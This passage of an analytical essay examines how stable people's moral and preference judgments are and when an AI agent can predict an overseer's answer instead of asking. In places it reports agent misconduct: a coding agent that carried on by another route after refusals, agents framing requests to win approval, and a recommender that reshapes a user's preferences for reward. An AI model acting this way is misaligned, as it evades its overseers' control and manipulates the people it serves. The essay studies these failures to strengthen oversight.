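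| | Weeks 1 to 2 | Weeks 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Changed rating at all | 49% | 43% |
| Switched sides | 14% | 12% |

The first correlation is about as high as the one Vecchione and colleagues found for young adults' core values over four years. A single rating of a dilemma is noisier than an averaged score for a value, so the comparison doesn't prove that moral verdicts change hundreds of times faster than values. But it does show that we can learn little from a single verdict. About one person in seven who seemed to accept sacrificing one life for five would have seemed to reject it a week later, or the other way round.

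Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that their results were similar to those of other studies, although dilemmas like these might be unusually hard to answer consistently because they pit strong moral concerns against each other. In 2017, Erik Helzer and colleagues had also found a correlation of 0.66 for such dilemmas. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general moral statements, one study found correlations of 0.68 to 0.82 and another found 0.46 to 0.75.

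People's judgments seemed to become a little more stable between the second and third weeks, as the discovered view predicts. But 47 people had dropped out or failed an attention check by then, and those who remained may have been more careful all along. People may also have begun to remember their answers.

If people had changed their minds for good reasons, they should have kept their new answers. But people who had already switched sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of switching the next time as people who had not. Since only 12% of all judgments switched sides between the second and third weeks, odds of that size imply that very roughly a third of the judgments that had switched before switched again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore go a bit too far when they conclude that the changes did not generally last.

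That is fewer than we would expect if people had fixed leanings and their answers varied at random around them. Suppose a woman says yes to a dilemma with probability *p* and no with probability *q*, and each answer is independent of the last. Once she has switched, she can either switch back (yes, no, yes or no, yes, no) or keep her new answer (yes, no, no or no, yes, yes):

switches back: *pqp* + *qpq* = *pq*(*p* + *q*) = *pq*

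keeps new answer: *pqq* + *qpp* = *pq*(*q* + *p*) = *pq*

If people's leanings were fixed and their answers varied at random, someone who had switched would be equally likely to switch back or to repeat the new answer next time, whatever their leaning. About half of the switches should therefore have reversed, or slightly fewer because some people moved to the midpoint of the scale. If the true figure was nearer a third, some people did change their minds for at least a week, or remembered their latest answer and stuck to it.

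Few of them seem to have changed their minds by reflecting. Although 46% said they had thought about or discussed the dilemmas outside the study, only 16% said this had changed their mind about any of them, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were no more likely to switch. The study shows little sign of the learning by reflection that Plott expects, though two weeks is a short time and people aren't always good at saying why they changed their minds.

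Still, 46% of people didn't switch sides on any of the six dilemmas between the first and second weeks. Most of the rest switched on only one or two, so the inconsistency was spread across many people.

### Rating a chatbot

Much of the value judgment in AI systems comes from people who rate a chatbot's replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these ratings to train a model to produce replies that people prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings may not reflect preferences at all. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked about the same political issues again. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion and answered anyway.

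Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 19.9% of PRISM pairs and 35.7% of PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

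These figures are hard to interpret because many of the pairs were not the same question asked twice. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, people scored different replies, nearly always to the same message, and may have had good reason to prefer one. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings involved requests that differed in how harmful they were, so the scores should have differed too. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs they include. It rose to 55% when they used a much larger pool with the same similarity threshold.

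The three pairs of PluriHarms requests judged equivalent provide a better test. They received 281 pairs of ratings in total.

| Pair of requests | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 58.2% | 24.2% |
| All three | 70.8% | 16.7% |

A sceptic can reasonably say most people were consistent. Seven in ten pairs of ratings were within 15 points, even though the wording differed and a 100-point scale leaves room for small variations. When one request was supposed to be more harmful than the other, people put them clearly in the wrong order only 7.9% of the time.

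But the overall figure is high largely because nearly everyone considered the question about bank executives harmless. On the other two pairs together, only 61% of ratings were within 15 points. The wording of the reactor requests also affected ratings systematically, with one version averaging 80 and the other 65. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have disagreed. To someone who knows little about reactors, a request to ignore alarms may sound worse than one to suppress an automatic shutdown.

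Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to work out why people were inconsistent. They hand-classified the 44 cases in PRISM where someone had scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to people having no preference, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, 4 to mistakes such as not reading the reply, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view.

One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues think nobody could have a real preference about such a reply, so they class these scores as showing no preference. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They class this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the person had in mind.

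These classifications are informed guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues based them largely on the subject of the conversation, and accept that a missing preference and a very unstable one could produce the same scores. A third possibility is that the person thought the greeting was fine each time but had no fixed score for "fine", much as Ariely and colleagues' students could rank wines but not price them. Because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with, we can't tell from them how often people rate chatbots without having a preference.

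Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show that those raters contradicted themselves, because the study measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as privacy, compared with how much they varied in general. Someone who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others terrible would count as inconsistent, though she might give the same scores again next week.

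Their more detailed results also suggest that part of the effect comes from using fewer raters. In simulations with panels of five, using only the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 requests, while using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The less consistent raters did judge requests less harmful, by an average of 13 points, so leaving them out would make the verdicts stricter, but not necessarily closer to what people think.

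### The same replies, three days later

Very few studies have asked people to judge the same AI outputs again after a planned interval. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small one, in which ten people compared pairs of replies to their own questions, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the reply much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The second rate comes from 29 comparisons, so random choice could easily have produced it.

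Agreement between two askings is always lower than response stability, so 68% is less alarming than it looks. Someone who gives her usual answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time will give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). These ten people were therefore about as stable as Keswani and colleagues' participants were on their least stable kidney case. Some of the ten people's disagreements with their earlier answers may also have been mild, since the second time they could say that the replies were about the same.

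*AttuneBench* (2026) mentions a participant who tried, weeks later, to predict their own earlier answers about a conversation with an AI. They got 80.5% of the yes-or-no answers right, compared with an average of 73.4% for other people's conversations. But they got only 60% of the choices between two options right, slightly fewer than for other people. This is only one person and one conversation, but it suggests that people may have no special insight into their own past choices.

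A longer gap between ratings gives people more time to learn. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rated AI-generated images of their own community and re-rated some of them six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The researchers found nothing ambiguous about the images whose ratings had changed. They think the rater had become more critical and was noticing errors missed the first time. If so, the later ratings may be better, but the rater could have been discovering what they had always cared about, learning how to do the task, or forming a new standard. A third round of ratings would at least show whether the change lasted.

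## On which questions can an overseer's answer be treated as already fixed?

An AI system that has to defer to a human overseer can ask her what to do, or it can predict her answer and act on that. Developers have good reason to want systems that predict, because answering every question would leave the overseer little time for anything else. But if her answer would change from one day to another, or with the wording of the question, it is unclear what the system should predict.

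### Asking less and less

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be human. At each step the agent guesses what the mentor would do and how well that would turn out. It then works out how well its own best plan would do in the worst case among the theories of the world it takes seriously. The agent hands over the decision if the mentor looks better by a large enough margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it handing over falls to zero.

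This agent uses its prediction of the mentor only to decide whether to defer, and otherwise follows its own plan. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe one that acts on the prediction itself. It keeps several models of the person it imitates, and gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it. It then acts with those probabilities and asks with whatever probability is left over. Suppose it has two models of an overseer who must approve or refuse a request:

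| | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The system approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1, and asks the person with probability 0.3. As it learns more about her, the models converge and it asks less often. In a toy example, the person is a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. Over roughly 12,300 requests, the system asked the travel agent about 487 times, and no client left.

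This system asks the overseer only when its models disagree about what she would do. If both models give her an equal chance of approving or refusing, the lowest probabilities for the two answers add up to one, so the system never asks and approves half of the requests at random. That is fine for restaurants, because the clients wanted variety and the travel agent varied her choices on purpose. An overseer who approves the same request only half the time is probably not aiming for variety. She may have no answer to the request, even though the system has predicted perfectly how often she approves it.

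A system can imitate someone as long as there is some regularity in what she does, even if that is only a fixed probability of saying yes. But we can claim that the system is doing what she wants only if the answer it predicts expresses a view she holds.

Overseers don't always seem to think they have settled answers in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. Before the day began, 35 of them set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and for 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", which put off the decision until the action came up. Yan points out that the categories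 may have been too broad for a single answer.

### The best possible prediction

However good a system is, an overseer's own inconsistency limits how accurately it can predict her. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *q* and the other answer with probability 1 − *q*, independently each time. Two of her answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the other one:

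agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Now suppose that a system predicts her usual answer with probability *r*. It is right if it predicts the usual answer and she gives it, or if it predicts the other answer and she gives that:

accuracy = *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *r* × (2*q* − 1)

Because *q* is more than one half, accuracy rises with *r*. The system does best by predicting her usual answer every time, which is right with probability *q*. A larger model or more data can't improve on this unless the system has information about the occasion, such as how tired she is.

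| Chance of her usual answer (*q*) | Two askings agree | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two middle rows show the steadiest and least steady of the repeated kidney cases. The true limits for these cases are probably a little lower, because people look steadier than they are when a case is repeated only a few times. As one would expect, Keswani and colleagues found that their models' error rates were 5–16% higher for the people with the least stable answers and rules.

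A developer can estimate the limit by asking people the same question twice. If *a* is the share of pairs that agree, solving the first equation for *q* gives

*q* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2

The formula works if everyone is equally steady. If half the people always give the same answer and the other half toss a coin, agreement is 0.75 and the formula gives 0.85, but the best possible accuracy is 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. For a mixed group, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the best possible accuracy.

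The same arithmetic gives a reason to predict her answer instead of asking her. If her usual answer is the best guide to what she thinks, asking her again gives the wrong result 20% of the time when *q* is 0.80, while a system that has learned her usual answer is always right. On a question she has faced often, a prediction might therefore represent her better than a single new answer would. But this assumes that she would stand by her usual answer. That assumption is harder to defend when *q* is 0.55, because she gives her usual answer only slightly more often than the other one.

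### Right without knowing her

Even a very accurate prediction doesn't show that the overseer had an answer before being asked. In the road-safety study, 67% of those who chose directly favoured the programme that saved more lives, compared with 4% of those who filled in a missing figure. Suppose a system has to predict the answers of equal numbers of people from each group and knows nothing about the individuals.

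| What the system knows | Its prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how people answered | Always the cheaper programme per life saved | (33% + 96%) ÷ 2 = 64.5% |
| How each person answered | More lives for choosers, the cheaper one for the rest | (67% + 96%) ÷ 2 = 81.5% |

The second system is much more accurate because it has more information about the questions, though no more about the people answering them. It can predict their answers because those answers depend on the procedure.

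A system can also predict an overseer's answers accurately just because the overseer approves nearly everything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests for permission. A system that always predicted approval would be right 93% of the time, but it would miss every request that users refuse, which is what asking for permission is meant to catch.

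### Five tests

The experiments on bets, noises and kidneys suggest five tests of whether an overseer already has an answer to a question. The tests are inferred from those experiments and are not an established method.

| Test | How to run it | An answer that fails or may fail |
|---|---|---|
| She repeats it | Ask again days later, among other questions | Who gets the kidney in a close case |
| She keeps it when the wording changes | Ask in different words with the same meaning | How harmful a request about a reactor is |
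| She reaches it from different starting points | Vary the first number, example or suggestion at random | The price of hearing an unpleasant noise |
| She keeps it when she sees a conflict | Show her both answers, in more than one setting | Whether to gamble with 600 lives |
| She has had feedback on it | Find out whether she has seen the results, including those of options she usually rejects | Whether she likes celeriac |

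An overseer's answer that passes the first four tests is fixed, meaning she would give it again and stand by it. The fifth test, feedback, checks whether she is right. Alice's refusal of celeriac would pass the first four, so a system that predicted it would be predicting her real answer, even though that answer is mistaken.

Ghafouri and colleagues offer a similar list. People tend to repeat genuine preferences over time and across equivalent wordings, act on them, and hold related attitudes that fit them. Checking whether people act on their preferences is a useful addition, because it catches those who say one thing and do another. In Yan's experiment, people approved 24 of 56 actions that went beyond the assistant's tasks and that they had said, minutes earlier, it should never take.

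Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that consistency checks can't detect when a person understands the question differently from the developer. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will rate replies consistently even if the developer meant "supportive". An overseer could likewise have a fixed answer to a different question. She might approve "archive the old invoices" every month, believing that the system moves them to another folder, when it actually compresses them and deletes the originals.

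A few repetitions are much weaker evidence than they seem. If an overseer had a 45% chance of departing from her usual answer each time, she would still give it five times in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Ten in a row would still be compatible with a chance of about 26%. The third test is harder still, because a person can approach a question for the first time only once. Researchers have to randomly assign starting points to different people, or to similar questions for the same person, so they learn more about a kind of question than about one overseer's answer to it.

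### Five requests

This section uses the example of an overseer who manages a small clinic and uses an AI agent to handle its files, messages and contracts. The confidence levels below are judgments based on the evidence so far, and no study has measured them for an overseer like her.

| Request | Confidence in a prediction | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Run the nightly file check, which she has approved hundreds of times | About 99% that she will approve, much less that she has thought about it | Go ahead if the action is narrow and easy to undo |
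| Post patients' records online, which would benefit nobody | Well over 95% that she would refuse | Refuse without asking |
| Read staff emails to find out who is stealing medicines | 80% at best, and possibly close to 50% | Ask, with both sides in view |
| Sign a ten-year contract with a supplier she has never used | No figure | Ask, and offer a trial first |
| "Tidy up" the clinic's old files, in words the agent chose | None from a single wording | Try other wordings first |

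The agent can be very sure that she will approve the nightly check. If she refused even 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 approvals in a row would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). But the agent is only sure of what she will click. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval by itself as evidence that the user wants it to decide for her.

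This seems right, though it would be odd to ignore 300 approvals completely. Yan suggests that a system could notice a pattern of approvals, propose a narrow rule, and ask the user to confirm it. The manager could then think carefully about one question instead of approving hundreds of requests automatically, though she might approve the rule without thinking too. A developer could check for this by occasionally inserting a test request that she ought to refuse and that triggers no real action. If she approves it, her other approvals are poor evidence of what she wants.

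A check that only reads files inside one folder is probably acceptable to her whether or not she has been paying attention. In the survey, 98.1% of respondents said they were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant other permissions, and 82.2% were more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment. Her approvals don't cover deleting what the check finds, since 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion and 23.4% said they never would.

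For the patients' records, the agent can rely on more than her past answers. People's core values mostly last for years, and in the smaller kidney study people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed. The question about the records involves no competing value, so wording and mood have little effect on her answer. In the survey, 61.7% of practitioners also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a machine.

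But Yan's participants show how little it can take to turn a "never" into a yes. The assistant asked to read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget, and to read private messages. Of the people who had set the rule "ask" for private information, 65% approved the first request and 74% the second. The day was simulated and no real messages were at risk, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at work. Even so, the agent should rely on the general rule only when it finds no benefit to weigh against the breach, because a benefit turns the decision into a trade-off.

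A refusal on such grounds also applies to more than the action she refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the same limits. If the manager won't let the agent post patients' records, the agent can safely predict that she won't let it send them to someone else to post. But if she refused because it had picked the wrong folder, another folder may be fine.

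The staff emails are different because security conflicts with her employees' freedom and privacy. Judging by the least steady kidney case, 80% is a sensible upper limit on how accurately the agent can predict such a hard choice, and it may do worse if she has never faced the question before. The agent could describe the request to her once as a way to protect patients from missing medicines and once as a way to monitor people who have mostly done nothing wrong. This is close to Kahneman's idea of letting people say which of their conflicting answers represents them. If she gives the same answer on two different days, the agent has learned something it can use again. If she doesn't know what to say, she had no settled answer for the agent to predict.

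Asking her still makes sense in that case, because she is responsible for the clinic, she can talk to her staff, and the decision is hers to make even if she makes up her answer on the spot. An answer the agent makes up for her has none of these advantages.

The ten-year contract is hard for another reason. The overseer may answer firmly and repeat her answer next week, but she has never worked with the supplier, just as Alice has never tried the vegetable. The agent also has no record of her past answers from which to estimate *q*. It could ask her about ten imaginary contracts, but that would only measure how consistent her guesses are. A three-month trial would teach her more, unless the worst problems take years to appear.

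The agent's wording may produce the manager's answer about the old files. "Shall I tidy up the old files?" and "Shall I permanently delete 1,200 files?" can describe the same action, and the manager may well approve the first and refuse the second. An agent that has learned which wording gets a yes could predict her approval with 95% accuracy because it has helped to produce that approval. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts often show a command instead of its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

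A developer could handle the effects of wording by adapting the rule that Cohen and colleagues use for disagreement between models. The system would take the lowest probability of each answer across several fair wordings, add these up, and ask the overseer with the remaining probability. For a random person from the road-safety study, the lowest probability is 0.04 for the programme that saves more lives and 0.33 for the other, so the system would ask 63% of the time, preferably showing both versions of the question. If the probabilities hardly change between wordings, the system can treat the request like any other. Someone other than the agent should decide which wordings are fair.

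### Stable, learned or influenced

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, AI researchers usually assume that people have preferences about a chatbot's replies and that their ratings measure them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is plausible when one reply is clearly better. They also think it can be reasonable to treat someone who picks the same reply 75% of the time as having a weak preference, and to train a model on it. But they object to treating all variation this way. If someone switches because the replies appeared in a different order, a model trained on her choices learns the effect of the order.

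A second group of researchers treats people as still learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that helps someone make a repeated choice, such as how to arrange her desk. She suggests an arrangement, the robot decides which one to set up, and only she finds out how much she likes it. If she already knows her tastes and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can choose whatever she has suggested most often, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long they continue.

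The same robot can do lasting harm if she is still learning. Suppose the new arrangement is better, but her back hurts on the day she first tries it. She goes back to the old one, the robot counts her suggestions, and from then on it sets up the old one every day. Chan and colleagues prove that a learner and a robot can get stuck like this. A better robot first tries the options for her, then watches what she chooses, and only then settles on her favourite. She can be easy to help even if she is a poor learner. If each result is simply good or bad, and she keeps an arrangement after a good day and switches after a bad one, the robot can infer from her choices exactly how each day went. The pair can then do as well as the best possible learner, though she would do badly on her own.

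This model fits the supplier's trial period well but fits the contract poorly, because she signs the contract only once. It also gives each option a fixed average value for her to discover. Chan and colleagues therefore share Plott's assumption, and their robot might be exploring to help her discover tastes she doesn't have.

A third view is that the system helps to form the preferences it is trying to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories. The first one is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one is worth 100. If all other content is worth 0 to him, ten conspiracy theories score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will therefore convert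 him.

The system could judge everything by Bob's original tastes, which would protect him in this case. But if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and find that each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

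Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat asking as an intervention. In their model, what happens to a person's preferences depends on how the system presents information and frames options, as well as on what it does. They propose limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline such as minimal intervention. Choosing the baseline is difficult because anyone who asks about the two road-safety programmes has to use some procedure, and neither procedure in that study has a better claim to be neutral. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open and say that it will depend on the setting.

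Their other proposal is easier to apply. The less sure a system is of what someone wants, the more it should protect her ability to choose later. For the clinic manager, the agent would pick a contract she can leave and make sure she can restore her files. This advice holds whether she has an undiscovered preference or none, so the agent can follow it without settling whether preferences are constructed or discovered.

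### Eight seconds

Needless questions cost less time than one might think. The people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action took 142 seconds for 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. If *e* is the chance that a prediction is wrong and *h* is the time it would take to put the mistake right, asking saves time when

*e* × *h* > 8 seconds

She has approved the nightly check 300 times, so *e* is probably below 1%. If a mistake takes a minute to undo, the expected loss is at most 0.6 seconds, and the agent should go ahead. If the action could destroy a day's work (about 28,800 seconds), the expected loss at a 1% risk is 288 seconds, and the agent should ask. Acting alone would then be justified only if *e* were below about 0.03%, and she would have to approve more than 10,000 such requests in a row for the agent to establish that.

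The larger problem with asking is that people stop reading the questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about how agents handle files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Each unnecessary question about the nightly check therefore makes it a little more likely that the manager will approve the deletion of her files without reading the request. Asking fewer questions doesn't guarantee that she will read the rest carefully, though. Yan's participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those who decided on everything, but they approved 67% of the unneeded actions they were asked about, compared with 40%. Those with rules were asked only about actions they had set to "ask", so the two groups weren't answering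 quite the same questions, and Yan can't say why the rates differed.

An agent's mistake is harder to notice when it acts on an answer the manager doesn't hold. She notices and complains if it contradicts something she firmly believes, but if it reads the staff emails because it predicted a yes, and she had no view, she may just accept what it did. The next time someone asks her about staff emails, she has a precedent to be consistent with, much as people who had priced one noise had a starting point for the next. She may then keep saying yes, and the agent's prediction will look correct in its records.
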